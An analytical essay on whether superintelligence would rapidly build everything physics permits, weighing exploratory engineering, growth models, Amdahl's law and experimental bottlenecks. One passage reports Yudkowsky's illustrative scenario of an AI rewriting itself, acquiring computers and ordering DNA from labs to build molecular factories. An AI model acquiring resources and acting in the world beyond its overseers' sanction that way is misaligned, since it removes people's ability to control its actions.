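# Whether superintelligent AI would close the gap between physically possible and built technology

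## What "physically possible" and "built" mean, and what lies between them

Physical law permits many machines that nobody has built. No known law rules out, for example, factories that assemble products atom by atom, a swarm of solar collectors that captures much of the Sun's output, or computers that use close to the least energy thermodynamics allows for a calculation. The gap between what physical law permits and what people have built and made to work has so far narrowed only as fast as people can think, experiment and construct.

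Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, might change that speed. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within "a year or two". Others reply that the need for experiments, unwritten know-how, manufacturing experience and waiting would still determine the speed, however clever the designers. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "possible" can mean several quite different things when applied to a machine.

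### From permitted to routine

It helps to separate five stages:

- Permitted: no known physical law rules the technology out, whether or not anyone knows how to make it.
- Shown on paper: someone has worked out, from established physics, a design that would function.
- Path known: engineers can name the development path, the chain of intermediate tools and products that leads from today's industry to the technology.
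- Built once: one working example exists.
- Routine: makers produce it regularly, at a cost that customers will bear.

The geostationary communications satellite has gone through all five, and its dates are fairly clear. The higher a satellite's orbit, the longer it takes to go round. At about 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, an orbit takes as long as the Earth takes to turn, so a satellite above the equator stays over the same spot. Newton's law of gravitation gives this distance, r, by the formula r³ = GMT²/4π², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth and T the time of one rotation. People could have calculated it in the eighteenth century, but it would have had no practical use then.

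Herman Potočnik proposed the geostationary orbit in a 1929 book, according to History of Information. Arthur C. Clarke proposed using it for communications in a 1945 article in Wireless World. Three stations spaced around the equator would relay radio and television to the whole globe. Clarke calculated that a simple aerial at that distance would need 94 kW to deliver the signal strength that American regulators took as the standard for FM radio. An aerial that directed its power at the Earth would need only about 1.2 kW. London's television service used about 3 kW on average to reach less than fifty miles. For electricity, Clarke pointed to sunlight, which carries 1.35 kW per square metre above the atmosphere.

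Clarke admitted that nobody had directly observed radio waves passing between the ground and outer space. He suggested testing this with captured V2 rockets or by bouncing a signal off the Moon, which a US Army team did in January 1946. Until then, the satellite was not quite "shown on paper", because this step in the argument had no evidence behind it.

He also predicted the path to these relays, but much less accurately. He expected them to be space stations with living quarters and crews, relieved and supplied by a regular rocket service. CBS News notes that he expected the crews to replace worn-out vacuum tubes, since the transistor did not yet exist. His timing was no better. In a letter printed that February, *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), he had put the stationary relay "perhaps half a century ahead".

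The first geostationary satellite reached orbit nineteen years after Clarke proposed the idea. Physicists at Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, and their colleagues made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957. Around 1959, engineers at Hughes Aircraft designed a satellite small enough for the rockets of the day, which is about when the path to building one became known. Their first attempt, Syncom 1, stopped transmitting in February 1963. Syncom 2 worked that summer in a tilted 24-hour orbit, and in August 1964 Syncom 3 became the first to stay at a fixed point in the sky. Commercial service began in 1965 with Early Bird, which carried 240 telephone circuits across the Atlantic, and by 1969 satellites over three oceans provided the coverage Clarke had proposed.

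Most of the time between Clarke's 1945 article and the Hughes design went into work unrelated to his idea, such as developing missiles for armies and better switches for telephone companies. A more thorough article probably could not have replaced that work, though a far better designer might have needed less of it.

### What exploratory engineering can and cannot establish

Clarke's calculation is an example of what K. Eric Drexler, the engineer known for his designs for molecular machines, calls exploratory engineering. Drexler described this approach in a post that Futurismic excerpted in *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). The method resembles conceptual design, the first phase of ordinary engineering, in which someone sketches a product and checks that it could work. Exploratory engineers can't go on to make the product because they lack the tools, but they learn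 what future tools could make.

Drexler's example is rocketry. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking or the engineering experience to build large space vehicles. But people understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure reasonably well, so the engineers who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

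Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the central calculation in 1903. A rocket's final speed is V = v ln R, where v is the speed of the exhaust and R is the ratio of the rocket's mass with fuel to its mass without. Clarke put the total needed for orbit at 10 km/s, including losses. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 km/s, so R must be about 22,000, which is hopeless. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.5 km/s, which lowers R to about 9. Such a rocket is nearly nine-tenths propellant, which is difficult, but dropping empty stages on the way up makes it easier. Epoch AI counts 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's paper to the first rocket in space.

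Strict rules separate this kind of analysis from daydreaming. In *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix quotes the rules Drexler set himself in the methodological appendix to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. Drexler rejects any device that would need materials stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models, and he aims only at "lower bounds" on what a class of devices could do. A lower bound is much easier to defend than a forecast. Suppose an engineer knows the friction in a bearing only to within a factor of ten. Forecasting the machine's performance requires the right value, but setting a lower bound only requires a design that still works at the worst value. The engineer can usually get one by making the machine larger or slower than it might need to be.

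Wide margins do not protect against a mistake of principle. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004) grant that some part of any preliminary design will almost certainly prove unworkable. How much that matters depends on whether the faulty part has a substitute. Clarke's relay scheme still worked without its crews because there was a substitute for them. But there was no substitute for radio waves, so if the upper atmosphere had blocked every usable frequency, no choice of orbit would have saved the relay. A sound paper study therefore relies on parts with several possible substitutes, and its author checks the parts with none most carefully.

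Even then, people disagree about how much an unrefuted design proves. Phoenix holds that scientists who cannot point to a specific error in the work on molecular manufacturing should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, is stricter. In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, he declines to count the possibility of a nanofactory (a factory built from molecular machines) as a scientific belief until someone builds one, because nobody has calculated a whole nanofactory atom by atom and reasoning from the best current theories sometimes goes wrong. But under either position, a careful design with no known error has reached only the stage "shown on paper".

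The method doesn't show when a device will arrive, what it will cost or what path will lead to it. Drexler's *Nanosystems* leaves the paths to molecular manufacturing to its last chapter, where the section on development time is modestly titled "some considerations". In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Drexler is right about what physical law allows. But he adds that the same conclusions fit a world in which technology grows at today's rate for a few more centuries until it reaches those limits, and also one in which growth slows tenfold and takes millennia.

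We cannot estimate the method's success rate from two famous successes. Epoch AI, which uses both Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to defend the method, concedes that it chose them to make its case and that the record might look much worse if it included every failed attempt. Failures are also hard to recognise. A sound design that nobody has built after fifty years may only lack a tool or a buyer, but from outside it looks the same as a design with a hidden flaw.

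Clarke's other forecasts in the article are a small sample that was not selected with hindsight. He wrote that atomic-powered rockets would probably arrive within twenty years and would raise exhaust speed about a thousandfold. American engineers ran nuclear rocket engines on test stands in the 1960s, but the exhaust was about twice as fast as that of the best chemical engines, and no such rocket has flown. Clarke was about as confident in the atomic rocket as in the relay, although he had worked out the relay in detail and had no design for the rocket.

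### Whether everything possible gets built in the end

A device that would work may still never be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The EA Forum's entry on the conjecture drops the restriction to important basic capabilities and covers all capabilities that physics allows. That version is harder to believe, because there are possible things that nobody may ever want, such as a mile-high bronze teapot.

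Bostrom argues that short-term choices about research change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. If nobody funds a direct route to a capability, someone may find an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. The satellite fits this fairly well, because the transistor, which removed the need for Clarke's repair crews, came out of research on telephone equipment.

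Bostrom also names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research goes on. The conjecture applies only if research continues, and extinction or a permanent halt to research would break that condition. He gives no date for any of this.

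In later work on existential risk, Bostrom called the end point of this process "technological maturity", meaning that a civilization has capabilities that bring its economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasibly attainable. Because the definition requires only coming close to that maximum, a technologically mature civilization could still have left a few physically possible technologies unbuilt.

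In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes a claim that sounds similar but differs in an important way. He argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. His reasoning is roughly that if some physical transformation stayed out of reach no matter what anyone knew, that fact would be a testable regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation would itself be a law of nature or follow from one. The transformation would therefore be forbidden, so every transformation is either forbidden or achievable.

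The argument is persuasive only if "physically possible" has a narrower meaning than exploratory engineers usually give it. Suppose an arrangement of atoms would be perfectly stable if it existed, but no sequence of steps from any available starting point can produce it. On Deutsch's account, the laws of physics forbid making it, but a physicist who checked only the finished object, as exploratory engineers mostly do, would call it permitted. Deutsch's claim is also about what people could achieve, whereas Bostrom's is about what they will achieve. Deutsch holds that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses, often by experiment, and that this requires matter, energy and evidence, among other things. He leaves open how much evidence is needed and how long it takes to collect.

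### Quality, speed and number

Bostrom, in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, describes a superintelligence as far more effective than human brains at all intellectual work, including scientific analysis and technological creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a great many minds, each perhaps no better than a human one, that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, roughly as people think better than other animals.

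An actual system could combine all three, but they help with different problems. Copies can try many approaches at once, but they help little when each step depends on the result of the one before. Speed shortens such a chain as long as every step consists of thinking. In the shorter essay, Bostrom imagines a mind that runs on a computer and lives through a year in one hour, a speed-up of nearly 9,000. If that mind has to wait a day for a laboratory result, it waits 24 years by its own clock, though it could use that time to plan. The benefit of quality is the hardest to predict. A better mind might need fewer experiments or see an approach that no person has thought of, but nobody can say beforehand how often either would happen.

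Epoch AI suggests getting around this difficulty by choosing a particular technology and estimating how long a specified AI workforce would take to build it. The workforce might be a billion systems that each match the top human experts, with a stated speed and access to machinery. If these systems could build the technology within a few years, so could a billion smarter ones. If they couldn't, smarter systems still might, but the estimate would help identify which extra ability an optimist has to assume.

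### Three claims

"Superintelligence would close the gap" can mean at least three things: that the gap closes eventually, that it closes within years of superintelligence arriving, or that it closes almost completely, so that civilisation reaches technological maturity. The completion conjecture supports the first if its condition holds, and implies something close to the third in the very long run, but it has no bearing on the second. The boldest forecasts require the second and third together, with nearly everything built within a few years, which is a much stronger claim than either alone. Superintelligence might bring fusion power and cures for most diseases in a decade, while a swarm of collectors around the Sun might not be built until a later century.

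Whether the gap has closed also depends on which stage counts. A laboratory that makes one atomically precise gear has built something new, but making cheap products by the tonne, or the billions of collectors in a solar swarm, requires the routine stage. The satellite went from its first working example to paying customers in less than a year, but other technologies may take longer.

Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical technologies will arrive whether they doubt the technologies' "ultimate feasibility" or only the timescale. Hanson accepts that physics allows full nanotechnology but doubts that it is near. In 2013 he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way there in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, which left one to three centuries to go. He warned against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". One reader commented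 that the estimate holds only if human minds do the work, and that sophisticated machine intelligence would make an acceleration quite reasonable to expect. Hanson's extrapolation cannot settle that objection, because his rate of progress comes from a period in which people did all the research.

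## The argument that superintelligence would close the gap within years

Those who expect the gap to close quickly assume that machines will take over the research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to far surpass people at all intellectual work would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because designing machines is itself intellectual work and such a machine could design better ones.

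Good's reasoning is about designing machines. Getting from designs to working machines takes further steps, which writers often leave unstated. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The gap exists mainly because knowledge and skilled work are scarce.
2. Superintelligence would supply both in vast amounts.
3. Reasoning, simulation and a modest number of experiments would yield most of the missing knowledge.
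4. Machines that build machines would quickly supply the physical capacity.
5. Somebody would want the result.

If all five hold, people and their machines would build most of what physical law permits within years of superintelligence arriving.

### What each premise needs

The history of the satellite fits the premise that knowledge and skilled work are scarce, since Clarke's relay had to wait for rockets, transistors and solar cells, which took many engineers years to develop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites broader evidence. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers in the world grew about twentyfold, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Each advance seems to take more research than the last, so a great deal more research should help. But some things stay unbuilt for other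 reasons. In *Preparing for Launch*, the American think tank IFP expects conservation groups to veto clean-energy projects and slow approval to hold up new drugs. If only this premise were false, designs would be plentiful, but the gap would persist wherever permits, land or money were the obstacle.

Superintelligence would, by definition, supply a vast amount of thinking. Whether it would also supply skilled work is less certain, because much of that work needs hands. Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies, especially the hands, are also far from good enough and break down too often.

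In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) raises a different doubt. He argues that nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise much besides coding. For most jobs the internet holds descriptions of the work but no record of the work itself, which he compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He concludes that AI will become superhuman in other fields only as companies deploy it there. This is mostly an argument that superintelligence will arrive later, since a system that is still poor at most work isn't superintelligent. But it also applies somewhat after superintelligence arrives, because nobody has practised running a kind of factory that has never existed. If AI's skills turned out this uneven, the gap might close in software and mathematics but stay open in manufacturing.

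People disagree most about the third premise. It requires that the missing knowledge mostly follows from existing theories and data, or that simulations can stand in for tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and least in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is very optimistic about AI in science but says that even a "country of geniuses" would hit physical and practical limits. If this premise alone failed, brilliant designers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Plentiful machinery could give them more laboratories but couldn't shorten a year-long test to a week.

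The fourth premise matters most for technologies that need enormous quantities of hardware. Without it, superintelligence might still produce new drugs and a working example of almost any small device, but not a solar swarm. The premise also requires a short doubling time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that roughly 10,000 humanoid robots were being made each year when they wrote. If output doubled every year, it would take about 17 years to reach a billion a year. A forecast of "a year or two" therefore requires machines whose numbers double within weeks or months, or a technology that builds itself.

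The fifth premise requires that somebody want the technology, pay for it and get permission to build it. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems are capable enough. AI companies are already trying to automate their own work. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if one country waived its permitting rules and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

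Lee gives a small-scale counterexample. Six years before the conversation, he watched a company's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked fine and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects upkeep and thin profit margins. If nobody wanted a technology enough to pay for it, it would go unbuilt by choice. Near-light-speed spacecraft may be such a case, since it is hard to say who would buy one.

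The full conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the premises are linked. For example, an AI that could do without most experiments would probably also be very good at designing robots.

### Who holds which version

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fastest version of this argument. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes three positions on what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. In the first, the gains shrink so quickly that little changes. In the second, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In the third, an AI rewrites its own software, acquires more computers and learns to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences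 to laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and builds molecular factories from the proteins it gets back. "Shortly afterward" it has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky presents this as an illustration and warns that any such story brings in many extra assumptions. The story depends almost entirely on the third premise, since a few mail-order deliveries replace what might otherwise be decades of laboratory work. If that premise holds, the fourth needs little further support, because the molecular machines do the building. One step has since largely happened, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and no molecular factories have followed. But AlphaFold is a specialised program, so this is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do with the same ability.

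Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similarly fast version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and hold that a superintelligence could do without most experiments. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra placed the book's view at the opposite extreme from that of an ordinary person or a mainstream economist, who would expect somewhat better medicine and slightly longer lives by 2050.

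Cotra's own forecast of nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within "a year or two", which Epoch AI quoted in July 2026, is less extreme but still very bold. She counts from when a vast population of superhuman agents exists, rather than from the first superhuman system. She also expects the agents to develop more powerful successors, so those that finish the spacecraft might be several generations more capable than those that started the work.

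With Lee, Cotra was more guarded about one route to such technology, saying it is hard to give a very low probability to superintelligence inventing tiny self-replicating machines through laboratory research. Lee agreed that enough smart AIs would probably figure something out, but thought it might take a different technological paradigm and decades of development. Cotra said they disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than top humans could discover radically new technology. This is mostly a disagreement about the third premise.

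MacAskill and Moorhouse claim, more modestly, that a decade with a century's worth of technological progress, or far more, is more likely than not. That decade would begin soon after AI systems collectively match the research effort of all human researchers, which would happen before superintelligence, though they allow for a lag of a few years. If Hanson was right in 2013 that nanotechnology was one to three centuries away at the usual pace, a tenfold acceleration would bring it in ten to thirty years, much longer than Cotra's "year or two".

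### A century in a decade, taken apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the argument is the easiest to check because they support it with a calculation. They first estimate the growth of AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Developers were using about 4.5 times more computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these increase the effective computing power used in training more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that, as a result, the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. The stock of chips available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent.

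They assume slower growth for their conservative scenario. Training runs stop getting bigger, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, which comes to about ten million-fold. In the aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in all. (In one passage they give the conservative figure as ten billion, but their own table multiplies out to ten million.)

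The step from cheaper training to cheaper running is weaker than it looks. The paper supports it with the price of running a model of a given quality, which fell about 500-fold in under three years. But a footnote gives a theoretical rule that halving the price of running a model takes four times as much effective training. By that rule, growth in the conservative scenario is about 100,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold. The paper replies in part that developers can use the gains to make smarter models, which may be worth more than extra copies.

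How much extra effort would a century in a decade take? The authors use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

g = α S^λ A^−β

Here g is the rate at which technology improves, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that ten times the effort gives only about 5.6 times the progress. The exponent β, set at 2.4, allows for easy discoveries running out, so that each doubling of A makes further progress about five times harder.

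Making progress ten times faster therefore takes an immediate 21.5-fold jump in effort. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, instead of 4, to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620-fold. The paper later rounds this up to "roughly 1,000x".

So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, the paper assumes that effort must grow another tenfold, or 10,000-fold in total. The main text doesn't derive the tenfold figure, but it gives qualitative reasons for thinking that physical limits would not be severe: fast fields could make up for slow ones, AIs could put millions of years of thought into choosing the best experiments, and AIs could train for research in ways no person can.

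A footnote beside the assumption comes closer. There the authors treat research effort as a combination of thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is the share of American research spending that goes on labour. They calculate that, if P stays fixed, the first jump in thinking must be 3.73 times larger than before and the later growth about 43 per cent faster. They don't multiply this out, but raising S 620-fold with P fixed takes about a 9,800-fold increase in C, almost exactly their 10,000. Starting from the rounded 1,000 instead gives about 19,000, still far below ten million.

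So the size of the allowance has some support, but only if the formula is right. The formula assumes that extra thinking can make up for a fixed stock of laboratories without any limit. It also assumes that the spending share, which describes research as people do it today, would still hold with thousands of times more thinking per laboratory. If thinking and equipment instead replace each other only half as easily (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), with the same shares today, even unlimited thinking with today's laboratories would raise research effort only about 3.3-fold, far short of the 21.5-fold jump. There would be strong reasons to build more laboratories, but then the pace would depend on how fast people and robots could build them.

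The paper considers a pessimistic model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same fixed amount to the speed of progress. A ten million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times faster, and the paper concedes that the case "no longer seems clear" once easy discoveries also run out. In the same model, the 10,000-fold increase that the paper treats as enough makes progress only about eight times faster. The paper's conclusion therefore depends much less on the number of AIs than on how well thinking can replace physical work, and the paper mostly assumes how well it can.

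Their definition of a century of progress also limits what the estimate can show about the gap. They define it as a hundred years of growth in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. At their baseline of 1.25 per cent a year, productivity rises about 3.5-fold. They say this could happen even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, as long as other fields advanced enough. That is a fair point about averages, but atomically precise manufacturing needs progress in that particular field.

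### How hard is each technology?

JS Denain and Anson Ho make a more general version of this complaint in the July 2026 essay that quotes Cotra, written for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They find it quite plausible that once AI automates AI research, the systems will quickly become far better than human experts. The argument also holds that enough such systems could build technologies like nanotechnology or solar swarms in a couple of years. Denain and Ho object that people have thought much harder about how good the AIs might be than about how hard each technology is to develop. That difficulty varies by technology, whoever the builder is. For example, a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe.

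MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation includes difficulty as the exponent β. But β is a single average for the whole economy, estimated from 1930 to 2015, so it doesn't reflect how much harder it is to develop a nanofactory than a better dishwasher.

Denain and Ho want a few people to supply the missing estimates. Each would cover one technology and give the time or resources a specified AI workforce would need to build it. A researcher would first define the technology concretely. Denain and Ho's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. Before making the estimate, the researcher would also set the assumptions about AI, for instance that each system can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a type of data-centre chip.

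Denain and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expect some readers to say that this work already exists. Forecasts of economic growth come close, but if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we could not tell from that figure alone whether people had reached the stars. Others point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as proof that physical things can multiply quickly. Denain and Ho agree but consider this weak evidence about what AI could do. They think exploratory engineering comes closest. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for instance, used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. But such studies rarely specify who does the work. Denain and Ho know of only one public example that does, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy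 with abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

They answer the objection that the future is too uncertain to predict by noting that Tsiolkovsky foresaw space rockets and Clarke foresaw communications satellites, and that futurists' general record isn't so bad. Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. They reply that a study of AIs that merely match top experts would still be informative. Forecasts that advanced AI could push economic growth above 30 per cent a year often assume only human-level ability, and have proved useful.

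Denain and Ho respond to the concern about uncertainty by saying that their task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because it only has to show a plausible engineering path, given enough resources, and not when the technology will exist. But the last step of their procedure is to estimate how long the AIs would take, which exploratory engineering alone can't show. Estimating that time requires numbers that a sound design doesn't contain, such as how many tests must follow one another, how long each takes, and how many machines a factory must make before most of them work.

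## Why steps that thinking cannot shorten limit the whole

If someone had those numbers, a short formula would give the most time that faster thinking could save. It comes from an argument by Gene Amdahl (1967), an IBM engineer who doubted that linking many processors together would make computers much faster. About 40 per cent of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, mostly managing data, which seemed to have to run one after another. He thought engineers might halve that share in a machine built for a single purpose, but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its original size. So even if extra processors did all the other work instantly, the machine would run only five to seven times faster.

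Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but his argument has become known as Amdahl's law:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If someone can speed up only a share p of a project's time, the whole project can become at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, however much faster that share becomes.

A ten-year project might consist of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for tests to finish and parts to arrive, so that p is 0.6. If an AI thinks ten times faster than the engineers, the six years shrink to about seven months, and the project takes 4.6 years, which is about 2.2 times faster. If it thinks a thousand times faster, the six years shrink to about two days, but the project still takes about four years and is only 2.5 times faster. Halving the waiting as well cuts the project to about two years, which is about five times faster than the original ten.

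How long a project must wait depends on serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. Four one-year tests add one year to a project if they can run side by side, but four years if each depends on the result of the last.

By the same formula, forecasts of a century of progress in a decade can come true only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of the century. If nanotechnology is one century away at the usual pace, the short end of Hanson's estimate, then getting it in two years requires that share to be at most 2 per cent. That is less demanding than it sounds, because for much of the century nobody would be working on the next step, just as hardly anyone was working on Clarke's relay for most of the years before it flew. A large AI workforce could remove such idle years, so they count towards p.

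### How well one input replaces another

Economists make a more general version of this argument using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one input with another when prices change. If ovens become 1 per cent cheaper relative to bakers, and bakeries respond by using half a per cent more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, a huge supply of one input soon stops helping because the other is scarce. When it is one or more, the plentiful input can make up for the scarce one without limit.

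The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in 2017. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, machines that generate ideas could in principle make growth explode, but the sectors that are hard to improve keep it bounded. Charles Jones has since developed the point with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. In the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economy depends on many tasks that are all essential, so the worst-performed ones, the "weak links", hold back the total. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share a of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

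(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity, and is below one. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for roughly a third. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by about 19 per cent (they print 18).

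At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling, 1/(1 − p). The same formula can therefore show how much the ten-year project depends on the elasticity. The table gives research output as a multiple of today's, assuming that thinking starts out as 60 per cent of the cost of research and that laboratories stay as they are.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
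|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.3 | 375 | no limit |

The rows are fairly close together with ten times the thinking, but differ by a factor of about 250 with a thousand times. People who agree about how capable the AI will be can therefore still disagree enormously about what it will achieve.

The available evidence favours an elasticity of substitution below one. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite for capital and labour run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still. They also note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3 per cent. If computing easily replaced other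 inputs, its share should have grown.

But none of this measures how well thinking replaces experiments, and the elasticity may change. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect growth, uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour replace each other. Its documentation describes this as quite simplified, because the real pattern of substitution is likely to change over time.

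The scarce input in Jones and Tonetti's model is human labour, which improves slowly, rather than waiting time. If people had to do 5 per cent of tasks for ever, infinitely good machines for the other 95 per cent would raise output only about 3.6-fold at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve. If machines could eventually do everything, growth would explode, but not soon. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is still just under 10 per cent a year in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the timing and predicts at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that automation will come sooner. Superintelligence with good robots would remove the labour limit but not Amdahl's, since a robot can replace a technician but can't make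 the cells the technician is growing divide faster.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar argument without mathematics in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. If an AI smarter than any person appeared one day in 2045, he wrote, not much would happen the next day. He argued that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the cells they represent, but someone has to check them against real cells, which takes time.

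Kelly rules out instant results but not fast ones. He accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, "hopefully" significantly, and would ask questions no person would ask. He gives no figure, so his argument is consistent with discovery running twice as fast or fifty times as fast. In his later list of objections to AI forecasts, which Boing Boing (2017) reprinted, he says only that intelligence is one factor in progress.

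*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, lists four ways to learn faster from experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose the most informative ones. All of these except using less material reduce the waiting, though running many at once does so only when the experiments don't depend on each other.

The reply also mentions inventions that came late for no obvious physical reason. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight was in 1783. Almost none of that delay was due to steps that thinking cannot shorten, so a cleverer person could have ended it quickly. It is hard to say how much of today's gap consists of such delays, because we know only the ideas that somebody eventually had.

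Another of its examples is less convincing. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, and the reply concludes that scientific breakthroughs may need less data than people think. But the participants had seen sharper pictures of Napoleon before, so they needed few clues to recognise him. A scientist studying a new disease doesn't already know the answer.

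### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei takes a middle position between Kelly and the people Kelly was criticising. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence adds, just as economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei wants to know what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful.

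He names five things:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace and many experiments must follow one another;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists have too few results to choose between theories;
- intrinsic complexity, since even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can;
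- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

These limits are why Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, a worry he attributes to the writers Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He expects the limits to be severe at first and then to weaken as intelligence "routes around" them, except for physical laws, which are absolute. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help build the larger accelerator that physicists need.

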